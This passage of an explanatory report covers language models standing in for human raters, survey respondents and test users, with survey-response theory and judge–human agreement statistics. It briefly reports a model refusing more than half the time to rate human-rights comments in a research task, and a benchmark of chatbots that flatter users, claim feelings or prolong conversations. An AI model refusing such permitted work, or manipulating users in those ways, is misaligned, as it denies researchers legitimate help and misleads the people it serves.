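# Simulated humans in place of human raters, survey respondents and test users

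## What does it mean for a model to stand in for a person?

Simulated humans are AI systems that rate AI output, answer surveys, or try out products and services in place of the people whom companies and researchers used to recruit. They are nearly always large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Social scientists began testing the idea in earnest in the early 2020s, and by 2026 pollsters, market researchers and AI developers were all experimenting with it or selling it. They disagree about how far to trust the results, sometimes only because one person is thinking of an opinion poll and another of a product test.

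### Three jobs

Companies that train chatbots have long paid human raters to judge which answers are good. A rater reads a question, such as how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and two of the chatbot's answers, then marks the better one. An LLM judge is a language model that does the rater's job. The developer gives it the question, both answers and grading instructions, and it outputs a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare chatbots and to train new models. Training on them is called AI feedback, and it appeals to developers largely because human labels are expensive.

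A survey respondent reports an opinion, such as whether they approve of the president. A model standing in for a respondent predicts what that person would say. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) compiled descriptions of 1,000 Americans for the polling company Verasight and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimate how each would answer 16 questions. These predictions have the same format as poll results.

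Test users supply behaviour. Suppose an airline wants to know whether its automated assistant copes when a customer changes their mind halfway through a booking. Staff or paid testers can play the customer, or a second model, called a simulated user, can do it. The developer gives this model a goal (move the flight to Friday, pay nothing extra) and perhaps a temperament, and it writes the customer's side of the conversation. InfoQ's *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, a podcast interview with Zhou Yu, explains why developers do this. Each step in a conversation depends on the replies before it, and the assistant may respond differently each time, so a fixed script with expected answers is a poor test. Developers need to test with many customers who have different personas, goals and odd requests.

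The roles differ in how much relevant information the model has. An LLM judge is given the same answers a human rater would grade. A simulated survey respondent has much less, because the model must infer a person's opinion from only a description of that person. A simulated user interacts with the real product but has to invent the customer's patience and confusion.

Consumer research is hard to place in these categories. Researchers at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive compared an AI method with 57 US surveys in which 9,300 people had rated their willingness to buy personal-care products. This comparison belongs with the surveys, though it resembles product testing, because people were answering questions about a product idea. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, it covers what they said they would buy, not what they bought.

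### How one model becomes a thousand people

A language model takes in some text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of writing, followed by further training (post-training) that turns the model into a helpful assistant. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, for the purposes of social science, as a black box that takes in one string of text and outputs another.

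Many different sorts of people wrote the training text, so a description placed at the start changes what is likely to follow. That is the whole idea behind a persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to imitate. A short one might read:

> You are a 58-year-old woman in a small town in Ohio. You finished high school, work part-time in a shop and usually vote Republican. Answer the next question as this person would.

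Researchers' prompts vary a good deal in length. Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, presents a very brief one in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*. It tells the model that it is taking part in a diet survey, gives a demographic profile, and asks for everything eaten and drunk in the past 24 hours. The model lists sweet tea with lemon, grilled chicken breast, an apple and brown rice, each with a weight in grams.

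The Verasight prompt is much longer and is written as a record of an earlier interview. One of its simulated people is a Black man between 45 and 64 who lives in a metropolitan part of South Carolina. He has at most a high school diploma and a household income under $25,000. He calls himself an independent and very liberal, did not vote in 2024, feels worse off than a year ago and gets his news from television. The prompt then asks the model to reason step by step about how this background would shape his views, and to give a probability for every answer to every question.

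This man is a composite. His age, income and state come from a real, anonymous record in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The Census Bureau does not ask about politics, so Morris and colleagues estimated his party, ideology and vote with a statistical model fitted to about 15,000 real Verasight respondents. The language model then estimates his opinions from the census record and those political estimates, and either set of estimates can be wrong.

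To simulate a thousand such people, a short program fills in the same template with each of a thousand records and sends the requests to one model. If the model gives three personas a 65, 30 and 10 percent chance of approving of the president, their average is 35 percent approval. With a full sample, the researchers also weight the personas so that the mix of ages, races and so on matches the country's, as in an ordinary poll. This is commonly called silicon sampling, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023 using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

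A thousand simulated people are still one source of information, though. In a real poll, ten times as many respondents cut the random error to about a third, because each person adds a new opinion. When Verasight went from 500 simulated people to 5,000, the average error only fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. The simulated people all share the model's errors about Americans, so adding more of them doesn't remove those errors.

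A digital twin works the same way but with a more detailed prompt, which contains one real person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. The aim is to predict what that person would say. Companies use the term more loosely, often for composites like the man in South Carolina.

### Four different aims

People who argue about whether simulation "works" often have different targets in mind. A small example shows how much these targets can differ. Ten people rate a new toothpaste from 1 to 5. Five hate it and give it a 1, and five love it and give it a 5, so the average is 3.

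Suppose ten people answer a question on a 1-to-5 scale, and five answer 1 and five answer 5. A model that predicts a 3 for everybody gets the average right but misses the spread and is wrong about all ten people. Another model predicts five 1s and five 5s but assigns them to the wrong people, so it gets both the average and the spread right and is also wrong about all ten. Only a model that is right about each person is guaranteed to get the average and the spread right too, and we can't conclude from accurate averages that a model predicts individuals accurately.

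Verasight's first study gave GPT-4o-mini the traits of 1,500 real respondents, and the simulated approval rating for Donald Trump came within about four points of the true one. But the model predicted that about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. Mistakes in the opposite direction must have offset most of these errors in the overall rating.

Gligorić's diet survey shows why it is so hard to simulate an individual. One profile is a non-Hispanic white woman aged 66 to 70 who weighs 60 to 70 kilograms and is on no special diet. Real people who fit it eat very different amounts, on a scale from around 500 to 2,500 kilocalories a day. Even a very good model cannot tell these people apart if it knows only the profile. Twins built from interviews are an attempt to get around this, with mixed success so far. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*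 (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were based on.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a report from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. How much this matters depends on the use. A company choosing between two packages may only need to know which scores higher on average. A political party looking for the minority that might switch sides needs an accurate picture of how answers vary, and an app that makes decisions for one person needs to predict that person's choices correctly.

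Grading a piece of work is different because it need not involve predicting anyone's response. When an LLM judge checks whether a program runs or a sum is correct, its verdict is right or wrong regardless of what a typical person would say. The same judge may also be asked which of two jokes people will find funnier, and then it has to predict their reactions.

So a buyer can learn little from an accuracy figure alone. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Simile, a Palo Alto company that sells simulated consumers, claims 85 to 99 percent accuracy. To use that number, a buyer would need to know which of these targets it refers to and what the company checked its predictions against.

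### Why replace people at all?

The most common reason for simulating survey respondents is that so few people now answer polls. Morris and colleagues estimate that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls and texts them, so a poll of 1,000 people requires contacting 50,000 to 200,000. The bigger worry is that the few who answer may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting cannot fix.

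Standing panels, whose members agree to take surveys regularly, do somewhat better. AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, recruited 24.9 percent of the households it approached, and 29.7 percent of the panel members it sampled for its July survey completed it. Multiplying these gives the 7.4 percent response rate in its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 92 percent of the panel members sampled in August took part, but the cumulative response rate was 3 percent because most of the people Pew originally approached never joined or have since dropped out.

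Americans will still answer surveys if a pollster takes enough trouble, but quick and cheap human answers have become scarce. Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026) reports a 30 percent response rate for a survey that began with letters to home addresses and followed up with a paper questionnaire. The survey ran from the end of January to the middle of June, and nearly half of the 5,511 respondents answered on paper.

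The price of human answers depends on how the pollster finds people. Verasight puts the cost of 15,000 interviews on its own panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each. Gligorić puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who heads its work on methods, says that respondents receive an average of $11 per survey. For a sample the size of the August one, those payments come to about $57,000, not counting letters or staff. A request to a language model typically costs cents. Vendors also promise speed. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* advertises results in under two hours, compared with weeks or months for a panel that recruits at random.

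These comparisons make simulation look slightly better than it is. Verasight's simulated Americans got their politics from those 15,000 real interviews, and the best-known digital twins are based on long interviews with real people. The saving comes from reusing human answers many times, and it shrinks as those answers go out of date.

Hullman and colleagues collect several motives besides cost from the research literature. Simulated respondents never tire of a long questionnaire, and some scholars hope to use them for small minorities, for elites who refuse interviews, and even for people in the past. These are the groups with the least human data to check the simulations against. More modestly, Gligorić suggests trying out several wordings of a question ("How often do you eat fruit?" or "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?") on simulated respondents before any human sees one. *UnexpectedParrots*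 (2026) describes a similar approach, in which researchers read the model's reasoning to see whether simulated people from different groups interpret a question the same way. Humans still supply the final answers, so a bad simulation does little harm beyond wasting some time.

### Who uses simulated people in 2026

Gallup announced in May 2026 that it was studying simulated respondents with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025, and that the two companies build a simulated respondent from each interview. Gallup then compares the simulated answers with real ones for individual respondents, whole surveys and the population. It says the early results are close enough to the real answers to justify continuing, particularly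 on topics near those of the interviews. It has ruled out using simulated answers for its published population estimates or in place of real people in its tracking polls, and promises to label them wherever they appear.

Businesses have been quicker to use simulated people. Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, and Dina lists Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront among its clients. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of its simulated consumers to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

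Qualtrics, which sells survey software, launched simulated panels of American consumers in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and scheduled British, Irish, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand versions for the first half of the year. Customers pay with subscription credits instead of a fee per project. Qualtrics' *A new way to get research insights* suggests testing five concepts on simulated people and then the best two on real ones. One customer, Loop Earplugs, tried its advertising messages on both audiences and found that they agreed on two of the top three, which is encouraging for a first sift but still one miss in three. According to MarTech Series, hundreds of organisations, including Booking.com and Google Labs, use the Qualtrics product that contains these panels, but it also contains human panels, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for the simulated kind.

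Political campaigns seem to be at an earlier stage. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast from August, presents simulated focus groups as on their way to campaigns. One of its guests, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, thinks campaigns should not use them to learn how voters make sense of politics, but could use them for small, reversible decisions such as brainstorming a message. He thinks that language models do well at average behaviour and badly at outliers, who often shift the opinions of people around them. Greenwood (2026) takes a similar view in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published in the campaign trade press, and grants that simulated voters may yield some useful predictions.

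AI laboratories mostly use simulated raters. In 2022, Anthropic published a method for training a chatbot on a model's judgments of which answers were less harmful, and using models to grade answers has since become routine across the industry. The same companies also use simulated users to test conversational assistants.

Pew Research Center is the most prominent organisation to have run its own experiments with simulated respondents and decided against using them. Smith (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* with "Not Really". In Pew's interview, Kennedy accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but maintains that the point of a poll would still be to ask real people what they think.

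## When does a person's answer settle the matter, and when is it only evidence?

Suppose a health company shows its new app to a woman called Maria and asks whether she likes it, whether the ibuprofen dose it recommends for her son is correct, and whether she could cancel the subscription. If Maria says she dislikes the app, no expert can overrule her. If she says the dose is right, a pharmacist may find that she is wrong. If she says she could easily cancel, watching her try would be better evidence than her answer.

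Ground truth is whatever researchers check a judgment or prediction against. Maria's own answer is the ground truth about whether she likes the app. For the dose it is pharmacology, and for the subscription it is what happens when she tries to cancel. A model standing in for Maria therefore has to match something different in each case.

### Preferences, facts and behaviour

A person's sincere answer also settles what their opinion is, as it does with Maria's dislike of the app. A man who says he approves of the president may be lying or may have misread the question, but only he can correct his answer. A model that simulates him can only predict what he will say, and if he sincerely says something else, the model is wrong.

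On questions of fact, the person can be wrong. Whether a program works is one such question, and a developer can check by running it. Suppose a human rater judges whether 100 programs work and is right about 80 of them, while a model is right about 95. The two will agree on between 75 and 85 programs, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. A second model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the rater will agree with the rater on all 100 but be right about only 80, so a developer who picks the model that agrees most with the rater will pick the worse one.

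In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that simple rules, applied consistently to a few pieces of information, tend to do better than people's overall impressions (cited in Suchecki and Florès, *Answering the persona, not the person*, 2026). But developers often can't check answers against outcomes. For example, nobody can follow every patient who reads a chatbot's medical advice, so developers may ask a panel of doctors whether the advice is correct. The doctors' verdict is then the best available evidence, but they can still all be wrong.

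What people say they will do is often a poor guide to what they do. A model could match every rating in the Colgate-Palmolive surveys and still be wrong about sales. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that, across the industry, agreement with survey answers cannot establish that simulated people predict the behaviour clients mostly care about.

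You can't tell from a question's format whether a person's answer settles the matter. Gligorić's diet survey looks like an opinion poll, but "What did you eat yesterday?" has a correct answer, and the respondent's reply is only evidence of it.

### Poems, harm and morals

Some questions, such as how good a poem is, can be treated as matters of fact or of preference. Critics argue about a poem as if there were a right answer, while two friends may simply agree to differ. A developer doesn't have to resolve this, but does have to decide what the ratings are for. If the aim is a chatbot whose poems its users enjoy, the users' reactions are the ground truth. A rater who prefers the sonnet to the limerick settles what she likes, but her answer is only one piece of evidence about what other people like. Much of the rating that AI companies pay for uses one person's preference in this way, as evidence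 about the preferences of millions.

So a model could in principle predict the average user better than a single rater does, but finding out whether it does still requires asking many users. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) generated 554,940 simulated answers about cultural tastes, 60 for each of 9,249 real survey respondents, and used the real answers to judge whether the simulated ones were any good.

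Calling a chatbot's reply harmful can mean several things. It can mean that the reply suggests mixing cleaning products that give off toxic gas. That is a question of chemistry, and a good model may know more chemistry than the rater. It can also mean that a joke would hurt the people it is about. That is a question for those people, and a model can only predict their reaction. Or it can mean that the reply breaks the company's rules, which depends on what the company meant by them. If raters give one overall harmfulness score, a developer can't tell which of these judgments a model is getting right.

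Moral judgments are even harder to classify. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compares average human moral ratings of 464 short scenarios, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space, with ratings from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The correlation was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Moral psychologists study what people think is wrong, so for them the human ratings are the ground truth, and GPT-3.5 predicted the average extremely well. But if some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks, the human ratings are fallible evidence, and a model that matches them will match their mistakes too. For example, GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. A psychologist has to count that as an error, but a pacifist might think the model's rating was more accurate.

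Other errors count as errors whether a person's answer settles the matter or is only evidence. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) describes Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on more than 10 million human responses from psychology studies. Centaur rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" as morally equivalent to cutting it off "to shave him".

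### Why a simulated survey is a prediction

When the question is about opinions, critics of simulated surveys often say that they predict public opinion and don't measure it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An opinion poll aims to find out what certain people think at a certain time.
2. A method measures something only if its result depends on that thing, so that a change in the thing would normally change the result.
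3. A person's answer depends on what that person thinks.
4. A simulated answer depends on the model and the persona prompt, and neither changes when the person's opinion does.
5. So a simulated poll predicts what people think and does not measure it.
6. We can only learn how accurate such predictions are by comparing them with real answers.

A simulated respondent can match a real person's answers and still miss a later change in her opinion. If a woman in small-town Ohio stops supporting the president tonight, a pollster who calls tomorrow can find out, but her simulated counterpart will give the same answers as before until someone rewrites the prompt or updates the model. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose training text ended before 2018, which would not have predicted how social media users' worries about privacy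 shifted after March 2018.

Digital twins weaken premise 4 somewhat, because their prompts contain the person's own earlier answers. A prediction from those answers should be more accurate than one from age and education, but it still misses any change of mind since the interview. Ordinary polls also involve some prediction, since weighting assumes that people who never answered think like the respondents who resemble them, but that prediction is based on answers people have just given.

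A measurement isn't always better than a prediction. In Pew Research Center's interview, Kennedy describes bogus respondents who race through open online surveys for the reward and tend to answer "yes" or "approve" to everything. A good simulation could easily be more accurate than a poll full of such people, but showing this would require a better poll.

Premise 6 matters most when a simulation produces an unexpected result. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023), Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues imagine giving a model a new moral scenario for which there are no human data, and getting a surprising verdict. People might react the same way, or odd wording might have thrown the model off. The only way to find out is to ask people. A successful check can also go out of date. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), Crockett points out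 that the outputs of commercial models vary unpredictably as companies adjust them. A simulation that matched a poll in March may fail to match one in September even if voters' opinions haven't changed.

### Do people have opinions before someone asks?

The most vulnerable premise is the third, that a person's answer depends on what the person thinks. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, collected evidence that answers are much less stable than this suggests. Only about half of the Americans who answered the same political question twice in 1980, six months apart, gave the same answer both times. The order of questions also affects answers. In one Cold War survey, 37 percent of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 percent of those who had first been asked about letting American reporters into Russia,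 which most people favoured.

Zaller and Feldman's explanation is that most people don't have a ready-made opinion on most issues. They have a mixture of considerations, or reasons that pull one way or the other, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A recent event or the previous question can affect which ones do. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed a man who couldn't decide about guaranteed incomes because he thought the rich were mostly undeserving but was also angry at "welfare cheats". The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering into four steps, each of which the questionnaire can influence: people work out what the question is about, search their minds for relevant thoughts, combine these into a view, and fit that view to the options on offer.

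An invented example shows how this makes answers unstable. Suppose 60 percent of the considerations in a woman's head favour a policy, and she goes with the majority of whichever three come to mind. She will say yes about 65 percent of the time. If a pollster asks her twice, she will give the same answer both times only about 54 percent of the time, although nothing about her has changed. The best possible prediction of her answer is a 65 percent chance of yes.

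This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a poll records fixed opinions, and it means simulations should be judged less strictly. Some of the gap between a simulated poll and a real one will come from chance or question order in the real one. But it doesn't show that simulated and real polls are the same kind of thing. The woman's answer is still a noisy measurement of her own mixture of reasons, and if she loses her job and some of those reasons change, her chance of saying yes changes too. If she had no settled opinion until the pollster called, the simulation was predicting an opinion she hadn't yet formed.

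Simulated answers also don't seem to vary as the theory describes. Suchecki and Florès gave two models the traits and values of 14,000 real Europeans and compared the models' answers with theirs. If a model worked like a person picked at random from everyone with the same profile, its answers would be as scattered as real people's. After the researchers corrected for each model's overall lean on a question, its answers were on average closer to the typical answer for the profile than the real answers were. When they repeatedly asked GPT-5-mini the same question with the same profile, its answers varied only about 12 percent as much as real people's answers vary around what their profiles predict. Some of that human variation comes from lasting differences between individuals, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much one person's answers waver. Suchecki and Florès nevertheless conclude that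 the model is more like a judge estimating a stranger's views from a few clues than like a respondent.

### Can models replace research participants?

The debate among psychologists is less polarised than the article titles suggest. Dillion and colleagues thought language models would probably never fully replace human participants. They proposed using the models to develop hypotheses, try out questions, and provide an extra check after collecting human data. They said a model's output should shift a researcher's beliefs only slightly.

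Harding and colleagues accept small shifts toward using models, but say these don't replace participants. Researchers never needed participants to develop hypotheses, and they still have to collect human data before a model can help check it. Harding and colleagues are more sceptical about using models to try out questions, because a model that processes text so well won't have trouble with a sentence that confuses people. They also argue that better models still won't replace participants, because moral views keep changing, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. I think this means researchers can't give up human participants permanently, but a model could still do well between occasional surveys.

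Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe, among other dangers, an "illusion of objectivity", in which researchers believe that a model has no standpoint, or can represent every standpoint, when it actually carries those of its training data and developers. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, they warn that simulated participants could narrow the range of research while scientists believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls this critique "correct but incomplete" and argues that models can also make it easier to study hard-to-reach groups, as long as real people validate the results.

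Proponents of simulated participants have a serious argument on cost. Nautilus cites exploratory research that cost $2,125 with simulated participants, against an estimated $375,000 with human ones. It also reports that proponents compare the simulations to climate models, which are useful for prediction although nobody mistakes them for the climate. The comparison is fair, but climate scientists can check their models against measured temperatures.

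### The right to be asked

So far, this report has treated human answers only as information. Some critics think people should be asked even if a model could predict their answers perfectly. For example, few people would accept a flawless election forecast in place of a vote, because voters are entitled to decide even if someone already knows what they will choose.

Agnew and colleagues extend this thought to research and AI development. They reviewed 16 proposals for replacing participants, including three commercial products, and took seriously the aims of working faster, cutting costs, diversifying data and protecting people from harm. One proposal suggested using models to study what to say to a person who is suicidal. But human participants can refuse, withdraw or complain, and one who sees something unethical can go to a regulator or a journalist. When a developer substitutes a model,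 some of these powers pass to the developer and others disappear. Agnew and colleagues think this is especially troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have excluded or exploited, and they argue that no improvement in the models would fix it.

The argument is stronger in some settings than in others. Few people would claim a right to be consulted about toothpaste packaging, and a rater who earns a few cents for each program they check has little power to lose. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that people often take part in a process without gaining influence over it. Polls raise another difficulty, because any given poll leaves out almost everyone, and it would be odd to say the pollster had wronged them all. It is more plausible that the public as a whole is entitled to have some of its members asked, with everyone having a chance of being chosen. This fits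 Kennedy's description of polls as a way for leaders to hear what hardships people face and what they want from government.

Simulated respondents may also harm public debate. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, conceded to Karpas that human focus groups were always a kind of simulation. But she worries that politicians will learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and repeat it back to the public, whose picture of reality will then have something artificial at its core.

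Some people may be happy for a model to answer on their behalf. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking them and then letting them monitor whether the model still represents their views.

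## How closely do language-model judges agree with human judges?

AI developers now routinely use language models to grade large numbers of chatbot answers. To check these grades, researchers have people and a model grade the same answers and count how often they agree. The agreement rate is hard to interpret because people also disagree with one another, and because a high average can hide one kind of answer that the model consistently misgrades.

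### What an LLM judge does

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the user's question, the answer to be graded and a rubric, which lists the criteria and explains what counts as meeting them. For the tenant who wants a deposit back, it might read:

> A tenant asked how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Score the answer below from 0 to 100 for correctness, completeness and clarity. Give 0 to 20 if following the advice would harm the tenant, and 81 to 100 if a housing adviser would have nothing to add. Reply with the number only.

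Some language-model judges give a numerical score, such as 74. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used a scoring rubric with five criteria and a description for each band of 20 points. Others answer yes or no, pick a category, or choose the better of two answers. Comparing pairs avoids the need to interpret a score, but it only ranks the answers and doesn't show whether either one is good.

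Different models can apply the same rubric very differently. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 chatbots for social behaviour that could harm users, such as flattering them, claiming to have feelings or dragging out a conversation. Three models judged the same replies with the same prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49 percent of replies for dragging out the conversation, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 79 percent. Huang and colleagues had revised the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of the rules, so the wording may suit Claude better.

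Models sometimes refuse to act as judges. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) collected chatbots' comments on government measures such as detention without charge. They needed a judge to rate each comment on a five-point scale from strong rejection of the measure to strong endorsement. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than half the time, so they switched to GPT-4.1.

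### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two raters each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 86, their agreement is only slightly better than chance. Two raters who accepted 90 percent of answers at random would agree on 82 percent on average, both accepting 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejecting 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1).

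Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It is low because each rater rejects ten answers but only three of those are the same. A developer who used one of these raters to catch bad answers would miss seven of the ten that the other rejects.

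If the same raters each accepted 50 of the 100 answers and again agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.72. So comparing percent agreement across tasks isn't safe unless the verdicts are about equally common in each.

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", a label that goes back to a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. The label doesn't depend on how hard the task is. Basic kappa can also understate agreement on rating scales, because it counts "strongly reject" against "conditionally reject" as a full disagreement. For scores from 0 to 100, researchers usually report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation can overstate agreement, because a judge that added 20 points to every human score would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

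### The human ceiling

A kappa of 0.6 might be excellent for rating jokes and poor for checking arithmetic. To interpret the score, researchers also measure how often people agree with one another, or with themselves when asked again. They call this the human ceiling because they don't expect a model to match people better than people match each other.

Several 2026 studies report both figures. Huang and colleagues had pairs of people check whether 90 chatbot replies broke particular rules, and later repeated this with 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. Samway and colleagues had two graduate students rate 100 comments on the study's five-point scale. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what 14 models do when a user tells them they are wrong, such as whether they stick to their claim and whether they offer evidence. One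 expert labelled 320 replies and a second labelled 100 of them. The table gives percent agreement, with kappa in brackets where the researchers calculated it.

| Study | Judge | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 90 replies | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.7% (0.71) | 88.9% (0.76) |
| Huang and colleagues, 180 replies | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% (0.65) | 86.7% (0.73) |
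| Samway and colleagues, 100 comments | GPT-4.1 | 80% with one person, 62% with the other | 56% (0.43) |
| Alnasser and colleagues, 320 and 100 replies | Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% (0.67) | 77.5% (0.58) |

These judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, or better, but the choice of judge matters. On the 180 replies, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a kappa of 0.59 with people and GPT-5.4 only 0.44, compared with 0.73 between people.

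These ceilings are rough estimates. With 90 replies, the human kappa of 0.76 has a margin of error of about ±0.14 by a standard approximation, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.76 could be noise. Agreement also varied by rater in the same study, where Claude's kappa was 0.43 with one person and 0.86 with another. Samway and colleagues' two students were within one step of each other 95 percent of the time, but they chose the same category for only two of the 11 comments written by GPT-4o.

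A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes. If two people are each right about 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68 percent (64 percent where both are right and 4 percent where both are wrong). A judge that is always right will agree with each of them on 80 percent, so it is slightly misleading to call agreement between humans a "ceiling". A judge can also score higher because it shares one rater's habits. GPT-4.1 may have read the comments more accurately than either student, or may just have read them the way the first student did, and two raters are too few to tell.

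A judge can also match the human kappa while making different mistakes. Alnasser and colleagues had a judge and two experts classify whether a model that had been contradicted kept its claim, softened it, dropped it or replaced it with another. The judge's kappa with the expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. But on the replies that both experts put in the same category, which should have been the easy ones, the judge picked that category only 45 percent of the time. When the researchers merged the categories into "kept" and "dropped", the figure rose to 85 percent, so the judge could usually tell whether a model had backed down but often not by how much.

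### When can a model replace a rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a yes-or-no test of whether a language-model judge agrees closely enough with human judges. It requires at least three people who have all graded the same 50 to 100 answers.

The researcher sets one person aside, say Ben, and measures how well his verdict on each answer matches the others' verdicts, then does the same for the model. Whichever matches better gets a point for that answer, and if they match equally well, both get one. The researcher then subtracts an allowance from Ben's total, because his time costs more than the model's. If the model's total is still higher by a statistically significant margin, the model beats Ben. The researcher repeats this for each of the other people and corrects for making several comparisons. A model that beats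 at least half of the people passes.

The allowance lets a judge pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and it is larger when those people are experts. Calderon and colleagues set it at 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowd workers. Suppose that, on 100 answers, Ben matches the other raters better than the model does on 20, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, Ben has 88 points and the model has 80. If Ben is an expert, the allowance reduces his score to 68 and the model beats him. If he is a crowd worker, his score falls only to 78, and the model's two-point lead is too small to be statistically significant.

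Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark in which judges compare conversations with two different chatbots. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that strong models' judgments on it agreed substantially with human preferences. When Calderon and colleagues applied their test to MT-Bench, all six models they tried failed. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict of three experts 68 percent of the time, but the experts matched one another on only 66 percent of comparisons (a kappa of 0.49), which made it hard for any judge to show it was as good as they were. The Calderon results are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have replaced all six models.

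*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor test for the common situation in which different people grade different answers. It draws three human verdicts for each answer and measures their agreement with a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two raters. It then replaces one of the three verdicts with the model's and measures agreement again. The test repeats this on many random samples, and the model passes if they show with enough confidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than a tenth. For example, if people agree at 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.67.

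One study tested 18 models on 20 sets of human labels for text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 combinations of model and label set. The models passed the study's test in 71 of these, and in 95 (47 percent) when each model used whichever of up to five prompting techniques suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 16 passes out of 20.

The task made more difference than the prompt. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on hate speech, on how persuasive a text is, or on one set of expert ratings of image captions. In a dataset about loneliness, the human raters agreed at 0.90, and swapping in even the best model cut this to 0.61. On the captions, agreement fell only from 0.87 among people to 0.85 for the best mixed panel, but this was enough to fail because the test is strictest where people agree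 most.

Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other, because a model can't make agreement much worse. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random starts to pass once human agreement falls below 0.1. Several of their datasets of people's preferences between AI-generated images, videos or voices are in this range. They advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

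A model can also pass the test overall but fail it with one group of raters. In a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all the raters together. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters.

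In this test, "replace" means that the model takes the place of one rater on a panel of three. A developer who uses the model instead of all three people loses the benefit of independent raters, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

### What a good average can hide

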